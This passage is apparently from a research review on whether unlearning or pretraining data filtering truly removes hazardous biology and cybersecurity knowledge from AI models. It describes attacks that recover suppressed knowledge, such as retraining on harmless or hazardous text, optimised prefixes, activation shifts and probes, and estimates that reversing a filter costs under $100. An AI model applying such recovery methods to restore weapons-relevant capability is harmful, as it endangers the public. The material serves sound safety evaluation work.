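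### Which recovery results hold up

The most reliable recovery results come from experiments with a control model that was never taught the material. Besides the invented names, the clearest example is *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025), which used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. After unlearning 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, a classifier recognised about half of them. So did a classifier that had never trained on those pictures, because it could generalise from other aeroplanes. The researchers then trained both further, using only the pictures they had meant to keep. The never-taught classifier still recognised about half of the 500, while classifiers treated with several unlearning methods rose to nearly 100%.

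The experiment needed unusual pictures because the never-taught classifier got almost all the typical aeroplanes right from the beginning. With those, the experiment could not have distinguished recovery from generalisation. Tests that use hazardous facts a broadly trained model could guess must have the same problem.

Deeb and Roger's main conclusion, that RMU and the simpler methods left most of the tested pretrained knowledge in the weights, also holds up. The evidence is strongest for the dates, where it is hard to imagine how the recovery training could have taught the answers and a second group obtained nearly the same result. The 88% figure overstates how much survived because it counts correct guesses as surviving knowledge. Correcting it precisely for hazardous biology would require knowing how a model that was never taught the material would have scored.

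The letter scores obtained with an optimised prefix are not a reliable measure of knowledge. The case against RMU doesn't depend on them, because Łucki and colleagues also restored its full score by undoing a fixed shift in the activations. The case against NPO relies on them more. There is good evidence that NPO hid the invented names, but its letter scores on hazardous biology don't show how much real knowledge came back.

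### Requirements for a sound test

A sound test puts the unlearned model and a model never taught the material through the same retraining. Siddiqui and colleagues say that the unlearned model should afterwards do no better on that material than the model trained without it. One such control may not be enough, because training involves chance. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) compare unlearned models with a population of retrained ones. They find that unlearned models often differ internally from retrained models by more than retrained models normally differ from one another, even when the outputs look right.

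Doing worse than the control does not prove erasure either. *UNO* (2025) tested unlearning on image generators and briefly retrained each one on examples of what it was meant to forget. With handwritten digits, the unlearned generators produced less of the forgotten class than a control generator that had never seen it, so they resisted learning it. With celebrity faces, they all produced more of the forgotten class than the control did. Each comparison used only one run, but without the control, a tester could not have told whether a generator was resisting the material or just didn't know it, or whether it was drawing on old knowledge or on what the retraining had taught it.

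The test also needs a limit on the information it supplies. Feng and colleagues propose that evaluators set and report an "injection budget". For a prompt, evaluators can count bits, though the count is only an upper limit on the information supplied. For retraining, there is no agreed way to measure how much a model has absorbed. The practical equivalent is Deeb and Roger's split, which retrains the model on one set of facts (T) and tests it on another (V), with a check that training on T does not improve performance on V in a model that was never taught either set.

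The adversarial compression ratio is another way to account for a prompt's contribution. It is the length of an answer divided by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it. If the shortest prompt that produces a ten-token answer has four tokens, the ratio is 2.5. A higher ratio makes it less plausible that the prompt supplied the answer. On WMDP's biology questions, Feng and colleagues found a median ratio of 2.50 before unlearning, 1.25 after RMU and 1.58 after NPO. They treat a high ratio as strong evidence that the information is present and a low one as inconclusive. Even a high ratio would be easier to interpret if compared with that of a model never taught the material, since some answers are predictable from the question.

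Testers should score the answers in several formats and report results for the original model and the control in each. Otherwise, a low score on written answers may only mean that the questions are hard, and a high score on multiple choice may only mean that the right answer can be guessed from the options. Feng and colleagues compared three ways of scoring the answers that short optimised prompts produced. RMU and NPO both looked weak when the model only had to rank the four answer letters, and both looked effective when the right letter had to rank above every other token. When the model had to write out the answer, the success rate was lower than the original model's with RMU and higher with NPO.

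A tester who recovers nothing also needs to show that the method could have recovered knowledge if it were there, as Deeb and Roger did with their half-frozen model. It helps to vary the retraining texts, including their sentence structure, and to choose the training settings on different questions from those used for the final score. Deeb and Roger chose their settings on V, the same questions they used for the final score, which probably inflated their scores slightly.

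Most of these requirements are easy to meet. The control, a model that never learned the facts, is also easy to obtain when the facts are invented, such as details about a fictional author, because a model won't know them unless it is trained on them. For hazardous biology, the control has to be a model whose developers kept the material out of pretraining.

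## Models that never saw the material

O'Brien and colleagues built such a control for *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several copies of one language model from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without the hazardous biology. Filtering is itself a method of removal, and the filtered copies show how well it works. They also show how a model that really lacks the knowledge behaves when researchers question it, disturb its activations or retrain it. Unlearned models can't show this, because nobody knows for certain what they still contain.

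### Training an ignorant model

Each copy had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with more scientific papers and examples of questions and instructions. The copies had the same design and amount of training, so large differences in what they know should come from the filter.

The filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms that rarely occur in general text. O'Brien and colleagues had used a language model to extract these terms from the hazardous biology papers that come with WMDP. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 91% of the total, passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents was used to determine which of the rest to keep. Filtering added less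 than 1% to the computing needed for training.

In one test, the word list alone caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues discarded every flagged document for some copies. For others, they kept flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens if the classifier judged them harmless. The scores below are percentages. The multiple-choice column uses the robust subset of WMDP's biology test, and the cloze column uses the cloze subset.

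| Training text | Multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Word list throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Word list, with the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

In the cloze format, both filtered models score at about chance, and filtering hardly reduces their general knowledge. The drop in cloze scores is modest, though, because the unfiltered model was not far above chance. After the usual correction for guessing, it scored about 15%.

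On multiple choice questions, the filtered copies beat chance by about half as much as the unfiltered model did. The cloze result is probably a better guide to which facts they have, because a model that sees four options can rule out the implausible ones with general biology or test-taking habits.

These are also favourable conditions for a filter. The filter terms came from the same body of papers that the test questions draw on, so O'Brien and colleagues were filtering for a known test. A developer worried about real weapons would have to decide what to filter without such a test. The models are also weak by current standards, because the team stopped once the unfiltered copy passed 50% on the full biology test.

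### Retraining on harmless text

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model after pretraining. This method changes the model's activations on hazardous text so that they point in a different direction from before, while its activations on harmless text stay roughly the same. On direct questions, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering, slightly better on multiple choice and slightly worse on cloze, so the benchmark scores alone could not show which model lacked the knowledge.

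The researchers then retrained both kinds of model on WikiText, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles. The model treated with circuit breaking quickly regained its hazardous knowledge, but the filtered models' scores did not change.

Both kinds of model received the same articles. If the articles had taught the answers or how to take the test, the filtered models should have improved too, but they did not. So the knowledge that returned after circuit breaking must already have been in the weights. Łucki and colleagues had no such control when they found that ten harmless examples restored most of the RMU model's score, but this result makes their interpretation more plausible.

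Harmless retraining restored the knowledge in unlearned models but not in filtered ones, which is the best evidence for the weak form of the artifact objection over the strong one. We would expect this result if unlearning suppresses knowledge and filtering prevents models from learning it. If every model that scores near chance still had the knowledge, retraining should have restored it in the filtered models too, unless something stopped it. It's hard to think what that could be, given that those models never trained on most of the material.

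An unchanged score would not be enough to show that a model lacks the knowledge if we didn't also know what was in its training data. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes experiments on models unlearned with representation misdirection, the family of methods that includes RMU. Retraining on a few samples of the hazardous papers, or of harmless biology papers, fully restored the lost knowledge, but retraining on WikiText did not. The unlearned models therefore passed the same test as the filtered models even though they still had the knowledge. Retraining the filtered models on harmless biology papers would be a harder test of whether they lack it.

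One could object that filtering doesn't remove anything, because the model never had the knowledge. This objection matters for whether a developer can repair an existing model, but less for the asymmetry claim, which needs only a reliable way to produce a capable model that lacks the technical knowledge.

### Retraining on hazardous text

O'Brien and colleagues also retrained the models on the hazardous papers, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. They did this four times for each model, twice adjusting all the weights and twice adjusting only a small added set. All the models improved, but the filtered ones stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model. The model treated with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little retraining. In the team's comparison, filtering withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as earlier safeguards.

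That result is evidence about security more than about ignorance, because this retraining supplies the content. How quickly a model recovers therefore doesn't prove whether it lacked the knowledge before retraining.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training text of a model with about a billion weights. They then measured how much medical text it needed before it could predict medical research articles as well as an unfiltered model. It needed 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words, which is the length of a novel and too little to cover a medical education.

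O'Brien and colleagues used about 3,000 times as much text, and their filtered models still had not caught up. The two experiments differ in subject and model size, but their results probably differ mainly because they measured knowledge differently. A model's average error on medical articles falls as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, while answering an exam question requires a particular fact. Using a similar measure of error, Rathi and Radford found little difference between a model that never learned the material and one that had it suppressed. The first, whose training data was filtered by document, needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to catch up as the second, which was treated with RMU.

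Glarou and Jaggi mainly wanted to make the filtered model harder to teach. During pretraining they added an occasional step that made the model worse at predicting the medical documents they had removed. The model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as without the step. Applying RMU to the finished filtered model raised the number needed to only 0.15 million. All of these models had missed the same documents in ordinary training, so most of the difference is probably in how readily they learn. Even the most resistant one caught up after retraining on text equal to 0.01% of its pretraining data.

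### Scores that rise without knowledge

Some attacks raised the filtered models' scores even though there was little knowledge to recover. In one, O'Brien and colleagues tuned a disturbance on 32 separate questions and added it to the models' activations. The models' multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but their cloze scores didn't. The researchers suspect that the disturbance brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

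In the earlier dispute over optimised prefixes, Feng and colleagues doubted that a prefix retrieves hidden facts when it raises an unlearned model's letter score. Here a related attack raised the letter scores of models that had never learned most of the facts, which supports their doubt. An evaluator who sees the same rise in an unlearned model should not call it recovery unless the cloze score rises too.

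The team's attempt to improve on filtering went wrong in a similar way. They reasoned that a model taught falsehoods about hazardous biology might be harder to correct than one taught nothing. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers in two versions. One contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other was radically altered and full of school-level cell biology. Adding these documents to the last phase of training slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions. On the other tests, it gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores.

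False statements about viruses shouldn't teach a model the right answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that text that sounded like biology made the models more attuned to the subject and so better at exploiting cues in the questions. The rewriting may also have left some true statements in place, especially in the subtler version. Either way, a few extra points on this benchmark are poor evidence that a model knows more.

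Probes can mislead in a similar way. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes to distinguish medical words from other words using a model's activations. The probes did almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones. They did worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model's activations can evidently indicate that a text is about medicine even when the model has little medical knowledge, so a probe that detects the topic of virology in an unlearned model doesn't show that the model has any knowledge of virology.

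### Hazardous text in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstract, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when they had it.

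Circuit breaking, by contrast, stopped the model from using the abstract, presumably because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text whatever its source. But retraining undoes circuit breaking, and no combination of defences withstood an attack that retrained the model and then supplied the abstract with the questions.

The filtered models pass this test by the practical standard of removal, which is that anyone who wants the knowledge back must supply it. Here, the prompt supplied the content. The result still shows a serious limit of filtering, because many models now work as agents that can search the web and find the missing text themselves. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find it without the model. That is less reassuring if the hard part is understanding and combining the papers rather than finding them.

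The same limit can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only when the user is a vetted researcher.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents removes harmless text and misses hazardous sentences in documents that look safe. Rathi and Radford point out that even stray text can matter, recalling that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. They therefore filtered individual tokens, trying to remove knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject, while preserving knowledge of the closely related subject of biology.

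A small classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In one version, those tokens stayed in the input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaced them. Both versions removed as much medical knowledge as document filtering did, with less damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford calculated

slowdown = (compute used to train the filtered model) / (compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error on medical text)

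For the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for the placeholder version. When researchers increase training data in proportion to a model's size, compute grows with the square of the size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model 5.5 times smaller, with some 330 million weights, so its medical knowledge was weak but not absent.

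A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with only about 21 million weights. The smallest model in the series had 61 million, so the exact figure seems to depend on extending a trend line. But other tests also found a large effect. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. A language model judging answers to common health questions rated those from token-filtered models correct about a tenth as often as those from the unfiltered model. One filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". It used medical words fluently but incorrectly, as one would expect of a model that had not been trained on the subject, whereas unlearned models often produce gibberish.

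The slowdown also grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, which is encouraging because the largest commercial models are far bigger than any in these experiments. But the slowdown is a relative measure, so a larger filtered model may still know more about the missing subject than a smaller one.

Token filtering also held up better under retraining. To catch up with the unfiltered model, the placeholder version needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text as the RMU version, while the document-filtered version needed 1.5 times as many. Token filtering also did not make the model harder to control, though a model that has never seen a subject might have trouble learning to refuse questions about it. After training to refuse medical questions, the placeholder model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and refused few others. The document-filtered model refused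 ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### When the filter misses something

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found a much smaller effect in an earlier study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They trained pairs of models with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss elsewhere. The researchers describe this as a 33% reduction because the margin over chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8.

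A three-point drop from such a low start does little to show whether the model lacks the hazardous knowledge. Even the unfiltered model scored well below what one would get on the biology questions by always picking the longest option. Chen and colleagues also left retraining for future work. Their study is better evidence that a developer can filter training data without harming the model's other abilities.

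It also shows how hard it is to choose a filter in advance. A large model prompted with a description of harmful content did best at classifying artificial test documents. But when Chen and colleagues used it to double-check a smaller classifier's decisions on real training text, the filtering stopped working, and the score on harmful questions rose slightly. They suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

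Filtering can lose most of its benefit when it misses hazardous documents. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering when half of the training text had no labels, so unlabelled hazardous text stayed in. The resulting models predicted text on the subjects that filtering was meant to remove as well as an unfiltered model did after 85% of its training.

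A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier makes a good filter if it is set to remove anything doubtful and the developer uses enough compute for pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues came to think that filtering too little is a more common danger than filtering too much, because removing nearly a tenth of the documents with a word list did little harm. Both results come from subjects with a distinctive vocabulary, which makes doubtful text easier to spot.

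### A module the developer can delete

Roland and colleagues, most of them at AE Studio and some at Anthropic, developed the hybrid method that trains hazardous knowledge into a removable part of the network. They call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer of the model gets a large main block and one small extra block, or module, for each hazardous subject. The layer's output is

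h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, E_core is the main block, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

Ordinary text trains the main weights. On virology text, the main weights and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. Training then always updates the module, but it updates the main weights only some of the time, half the time in the most realistic experiment. The main weights therefore still pick up a little virology, so the separation is only partial. Afterwards, the developer can delete the module and publish the rest, or keep the module and switch it on for approved users. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

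The realistic experiment used a model with 800 million weights, 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a relatively rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. The researchers then retrained each model on about half a million tokens of the missing subject. Filtered models and models with deleted modules both resisted relearning it, while a model treated with MaxEnt, an ordinary unlearning method, relearned most of what it had lost.

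GRAM did better than filtering when half the labels were missing. With the module deleted, the GRAM model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as the unfiltered model did after 60% of its training. The filtered model predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did after 85%. Roland and colleagues think that once the virology module has specialised, unlabelled virology text mostly changes that module too, but they have not yet tested this directly.

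SGTM, an earlier method, resisted retraining about as well as data filtering did. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes using it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The model took 350 steps of retraining, or about 91 million tokens, to relearn the subject. A model trained on strictly filtered data also took 350 steps, and one trained with a looser filter took 325.

These methods matter for the artifact objection because the complete network learned the subject, and deleting part of the network then removed most of that knowledge. If the results hold up, learned knowledge can be removed. Ordinary unlearning struggles because it has to find knowledge that has already spread through the weights, whereas GRAM controls where the knowledge goes from the start. But the developer must choose the subjects before training, so GRAM can't fix a model that was already trained without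 it.

The evidence is still preliminary. Roland and colleagues measured prediction error rather than performance on hazardous tasks, and they expect that a larger retraining effort would recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model. In their tests on models of up to 5 billion weights, removal became more effective as size increased, relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, but larger models were still better than smaller ones at the missing subjects. Anthropic adds that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either filtering or GRAM to separate.

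### The price of reversing a filter

Critics of filtering point out that retraining a model is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that anyone could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues had reported that four retraining runs took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so one run takes close to 10 chip-hours and costs about $50 at $5 an hour. Maiwald and colleagues restored filtered protein models, which are a different kind of model, for about $80.

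After those runs, the filtered language models were still below the unfiltered one, so the $50 bought only a partial reversal. This doesn't help the defender much, because O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can manage 100 steps of retraining can probably manage thousands more at very little extra cost.

They argue that the real obstacle for an attacker is getting suitable text for retraining. Creating WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble good retraining material. Maiwald and colleagues partly agree, noting that their estimate assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset and that some attackers lack the skill to retrain a model.

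However, the $200,000 is a poor guide to an attacker's costs, because it covered expert-written questions as well as the collection of papers, and an attacker needs only the papers. For WMDP, those came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. An attacker could also find similar text with the same kind of classifier that developers use to remove it. The reply is more convincing for knowledge that isn't in the open literature, such as the unwritten details that make a laboratory procedure work, but a model trained on public text would have learned little of that anyway.

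So filtering is a modest barrier against a competent attacker who already has the relevant papers, and a much better one against someone who would have relied on the model for their contents. The low price of computing doesn't show that the filtered model already had the knowledge, because an attacker who must find the hazardous text and train the model on it is supplying the content, as erasure is supposed to require.

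### What developers disclose

It is unclear how far this applies to the models people use. Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading developers filter their training data for safety in some basic way, and Maiwald and colleagues described the practice in October as widely used in production models. OpenAI, for example, mentions it in the model card for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it has published.

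Developers' documents do little more than mention filtering. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed developers' statements in 2025, including those from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and found that none gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much, by what method or how it had checked the result. Even a full description of the filter would not be enough for outsiders to repeat the comparison in *Deep Ignorance*. They would also need a copy of the same model trained without the filter, which a developer has little reason to pay for at full scale.

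GRAM is further from use. Anthropic says that none of its production models use the method and that it isn't sure any ever will. The method has drawn some interest for models with public weights, since a developer could delete the hazardous modules before release. According to AE Studio's company newsletter *GRAM momentum edition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named GRAM in 2026 as a promising way to make such models safer.

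## Knowledge that can be rebuilt from what remains

Filters and deletable modules control which text shapes a model, but not what the model can infer from the remaining text. How much of the missing knowledge it can rebuild depends on the kind of knowledge. Hazardous technical knowledge includes several kinds, so a single answer about whether it can be removed will be wrong for some of it.

### Facts, patterns and skills

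An isolated fact is one that nothing else implies, such as an invented person's birthday. A pattern is a regularity that a model can learn from some cases and apply to others. For example, someone who has learned to conjugate twenty regular French verbs can conjugate another without having seen it. A skill is the ability to do a task on new material, such as finding the error in a program. Skills draw on many facts and patterns, most of which have other uses.

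Information theory offers a rough way to state the difference. Let K be the knowledge a developer withholds and R the rest of the training text. Then

H(K) = I(K; R) + H(K | R)

Here H(K) is the total uncertainty about K for someone who starts with nothing. I(K; R) is the part the remaining text could resolve, and H(K | R) is the part that must come from outside it. For 100 random birthdays, I(K; R) is zero and H(K | R) is about 850 bits. For the multiplication tables, H(K | R) is zero if the remaining text teaches addition, so withholding the tables only means that a student has to work them out.

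I(K; R) is an upper limit on what a model can rebuild, and a weak model will fall well short of it. Xu and colleagues account for this gap with "usable information", which depends on the observer's methods, so a better learner gets more out of the same text.

Hazardous biology includes isolated facts, such as the result of a particular experiment; patterns, such as how a protein's sequence affects what it does; and skills, such as working out why an experiment failed. Computer security also includes both facts, such as a flaw in one version of one program, and skills, such as finding new flaws. Filtering should work best on isolated facts and worst on skills that share most of their parts with harmless ones.

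Even isolated facts can be hard to unlearn if the training text mixes them with others. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, trained models on invented biographies and then tried to remove some of the facts. Removal was much harder when a passage combined facts to forget with facts to keep, and easier when each fact had its own sentence or when the whole passage was to be forgotten. Facts that the model had seen in several wordings were also harder to remove, unless the facts to keep had several wordings too.

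These experiments used fine-tuned models, but they suggest one reason why Deeb and Roger could remove invented birthdays but not real dates. Ordinary text rarely presents a date by itself. Hazardous biology has the same problem, since a research paper may contain one dangerous detail among pages of harmless ones.

### What a model learns without the examples

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) measured how much of a missing skill a model picks up from the rest of its training. Much of their work used chess, where a program can check every answer. They trained models to predict the next move in recorded games. When a player's king is under attack, or "in check", the rules require a reply that ends the attack. They left those replies in the text but never trained some of the models to predict them.

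When the king was in check, one such model put 48% of its probability on illegal moves that would have been legal without the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. It had not learned that a player must respond to check. But the legal move it rated most likely matched the human's move 64% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 68% and far above the 30% expected by chance.

Those models could still read replies to check, so Marosi and Antal also trained models on games in which no check ever occurred. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the human's move first among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, while fully trained models did so in 68% to 71%. A stricter test used pairs of positions in which the same two moves swapped legality. The smallest model preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% of pairs, and the largest did in 78%. Fully trained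 models scored 93% to 97%, and a model that ignored the board would have scored zero. The models had therefore rebuilt part of the rule from games that never showed it, and the largest had rebuilt more of it than the smallest.

The models that had missed training on replies to check also learned them quickly. Once trained on these replies, they reached a set level of performance with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or 3% to 7.5% when a short warm-up on other moves is counted.

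A trained model might learn anything faster than a new one. To test this, Marosi and Antal created a scrambled rule by shuffling the labels of the correct replies. New models learned the true and scrambled rules equally fast. The partly trained chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the true one, so they had learned something about the true rule in particular from ordinary chess. Like a never-taught model in tests of facts, this control separates specific knowledge from a general readiness to learn in tests of skills.

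For chess, they describe the contribution of the rest of the text with a simple formula:

odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0)

Here f is the share of the skill's examples that the model trains on, and odds(f) is the odds that it gives a legal reply to check, compared across models that predict other moves equally well. A model trained only on the other games has odds(0), which was about 13% of odds(1) early in training and about 1.4% later. A model trained without the examples therefore falls further behind one trained on all of them as training goes on.

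Over the same period, the model missing the skill becomes easier to teach. Past a certain stage, each time the fully trained model's odds grew by a factor of 2.7, the other model needed about a tenth as much data to reach a fixed level. Among models that scored near the bottom on the missing skill, that score predicted which of two would learn faster only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, while a measure based on general progress was right 85% of the time. A model that nearly has a skill could therefore get the same low benchmark score as one that is far from having it.

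Marosi and Antal found something similar with facts. They withheld training on the names of countries' capitals from models with 7 billion weights. By the end of training, these models could learn the capitals with 1% to 2% of the data a new model needed. They needed 12 times as much data to learn a scrambled list of capitals as the true one, although the two lists were almost equally hard for a new model to learn. A great deal of ordinary text connects Paris with France, even though capitals look like isolated facts. The experiment may overstate what a real filter would leave behind, because the sentences that named the capitals stayed in the text given to the models.

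Filtering still differs from unlearning. Chess models that had never trained on a skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to learn it as models that had learned it and then lost it through unlearning or lack of practice.

A developer can also reduce what a model rebuilds by removing neighbouring material. When the researchers withheld other positions in which a careless move would expose the king, the estimated contribution of the remaining games fell by 63%. Withholding random groups of positions lowered it by 19% or 33%. But the developer often wants to keep the neighbouring material. Glarou and Jaggi avoid some of that loss by making the model actively bad at the missing subject during pretraining, and they found that larger models had a better trade-off between resistance and damage.

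### A genome model that never saw certain viruses

Patterns matter even more in models trained directly on biological sequences. Evo 2 is an open model that predicts DNA much as a language model predicts text. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduces BioRiskEval, a set of tests for how well this exclusion worked.

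Biologists group species into genera and genera into families. Wei and colleagues retrained Evo 2 on viruses from one genus while holding out a single species. Within 50 training steps, the model predicted the held-out species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. When they held out a whole genus and retrained on the rest of its family, the model improved much more slowly. In one family, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a sequence, fell by about 20% but stayed above its level for harmless DNA. In another, perplexity hardly changed.

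Evo 2 had never trained on these viruses, so it would be misleading to call the quick result recovery. Species in the same genus are so alike that the retraining data came close to containing the answer. In Deeb and Roger's terms, a split by species fails because a model can learn about one part from the other, while a split by genus comes closer to separating them. A developer's filter therefore has to cover whole groups of related viruses, since removing one species achieves little if its relatives are still available.

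Wei and colleagues also tested whether Evo 2 could predict how mutations affect the way viral proteins work. They compared its ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The model's own output scored 0.034, while a probe on its activations scored 0.159, about the same as a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. They conclude that the knowledge was already inside Evo 2.

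The probe could also have learned much of this from its own training data. That data contained 5,600 measured mutations from the same experiments as the test data, so it gave the probe direct information about the proteins in question. Wei and colleagues ran the same kind of probe on a Llama language model that had not been trained on genomes. The probe scored 52.8% higher on Evo 2, which puts the Llama score at about 0.104. Roughly two-thirds of the probe's score on Evo 2 therefore required no training on DNA.

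Training Evo 2 on the missing viral genomes raised the score of its output from 0.034 to 0.164 but barely changed the probe's score. If the probe had been using knowledge about these viruses, its score should have risen too. It seems more likely that Evo 2 had learned general features of genes from other organisms, and that the probe learned from the laboratory measurements how those features relate to viral proteins. But about 0.16 may also be the most a model like this can achieve, in which case the unchanged score is weak evidence about what the probe was using.

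A second probe, trained on only 37 examples, predicted the virulence of different strains of one virus with a correlation of 0.46, compared with about 0.26 for Llama. With so few examples, more of the useful information probably came from Evo 2. But strains of one virus are closely related, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising which ones resemble each other.

So the filter left a useful pattern in place, and the probe supplied at least part of what was missing. Holding out entire proteins from the probe's training would help show how much each contributed. Wei and colleagues describe the correlations as modest and not readily exploitable, and they don't claim that filtering is useless.

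### Protein models with and without viral data

Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered copy of Evo 2 to compare with the filtered one. Maiwald and colleagues, whose group includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, trained both filtered and unfiltered models. These models predict protein sequences and range from 8 million to 3 billion weights. At the largest size, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the rank correlation on viral mutations by 0.124 but barely changed performance on other proteins.

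The effect of model size shows how much the filtered models learned about viruses from the remaining data. The table gives the improvement in rank correlation from the smallest model to the largest.

| Training data | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | +0.196 | +0.232 |
| Without viral proteins | +0.071 | +0.231 |

The filtered models got about 36% of the improvement on viral proteins without training on any, though the uncertainty is large (13% to 60%). The rest evidently depended on viral data. One family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, while performance on some other families hardly changed. The unfiltered models may not have learned much about those families either.

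Maiwald and colleagues then trained the largest models on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. The filtered model's correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. But the unfiltered model also improved, to about 0.305, so the gap between the two models only narrowed from about 0.12 to 0.09. Most of the filtered model's rise came from getting better at the task, which helped both models, rather than from undoing the filter. On a second set of tests, the same training closed only 33% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score.

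Retraining on the missing viral proteins restored almost all of the lost performance and cost at most about $80 in computing. In one test, the largest model needed three to six times as much computing as the next largest.

This increase with model size seems to conflict with Marosi and Antal's finding that more advanced models need less data, but the two studies set different targets. Marosi and Antal measured the data needed to reach a fixed level of skill. Maiwald and colleagues required each filtered model to match an unfiltered one of the same size, and that target rises as models grow. A larger model can learn faster and still have more to learn before it matches its unfiltered counterpart. For a specific danger, the fixed level is probably the better measure, since an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the task.

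Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so the exact trend is uncertain. Their results on transfer between groups agree with those on Evo 2. When they removed only some viral families from the training data, performance fell mostly on those families. Protein models seem to need examples from a family to perform well on it, which makes biological data a relatively favourable case for filtering.

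### Why computer security is harder

Much of what makes someone good at attacking computers also makes them a good programmer. Attackers and programmers both need to read unfamiliar code and work out what it does with unexpected input. If a web form crashes when someone enters a very long name, a programmer has to understand what the program did with the extra letters to fix it. The same understanding might help an attacker exploit the flaw, since the difference lies largely in how the person uses it.

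Ordinary code and its documentation contain much of what a filter for attack skill is meant to withhold. A developer could remove code altogether, but the resulting model couldn't program. Li and colleagues tried to limit WMDP's questions to mainly offensive knowledge, but they still warn that unlearning cybersecurity knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers. They suggest giving approved security professionals the original model and everyone else the unlearned one.

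Unlearning often lowers scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions less than on its biology questions. Most of that difference may come from the starting scores rather than from cybersecurity knowledge being harder to remove, since Zephyr started only half as far above chance in cybersecurity as in biology. Xiao and colleagues found that RMU lowered a stronger model's cybersecurity score almost nine-tenths of the way to chance.

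The content of the questions may also matter, since a method that reacts to hazardous text may not react to ordinary-looking code. Deeb and Roger left skill exercises out of their version of WMDP, and Xiao and colleagues followed the same procedure, so the large drop may mostly concern facts.

Deeb and Roger had good reason to leave the exercises out, because their test works only if retraining on one part of the removed material, T, teaches the model nothing about the held-out part, V. A model that never knew how to find a certain kind of programming error would learn how from fifty exercises in T, and so would also improve on the fifty in V.

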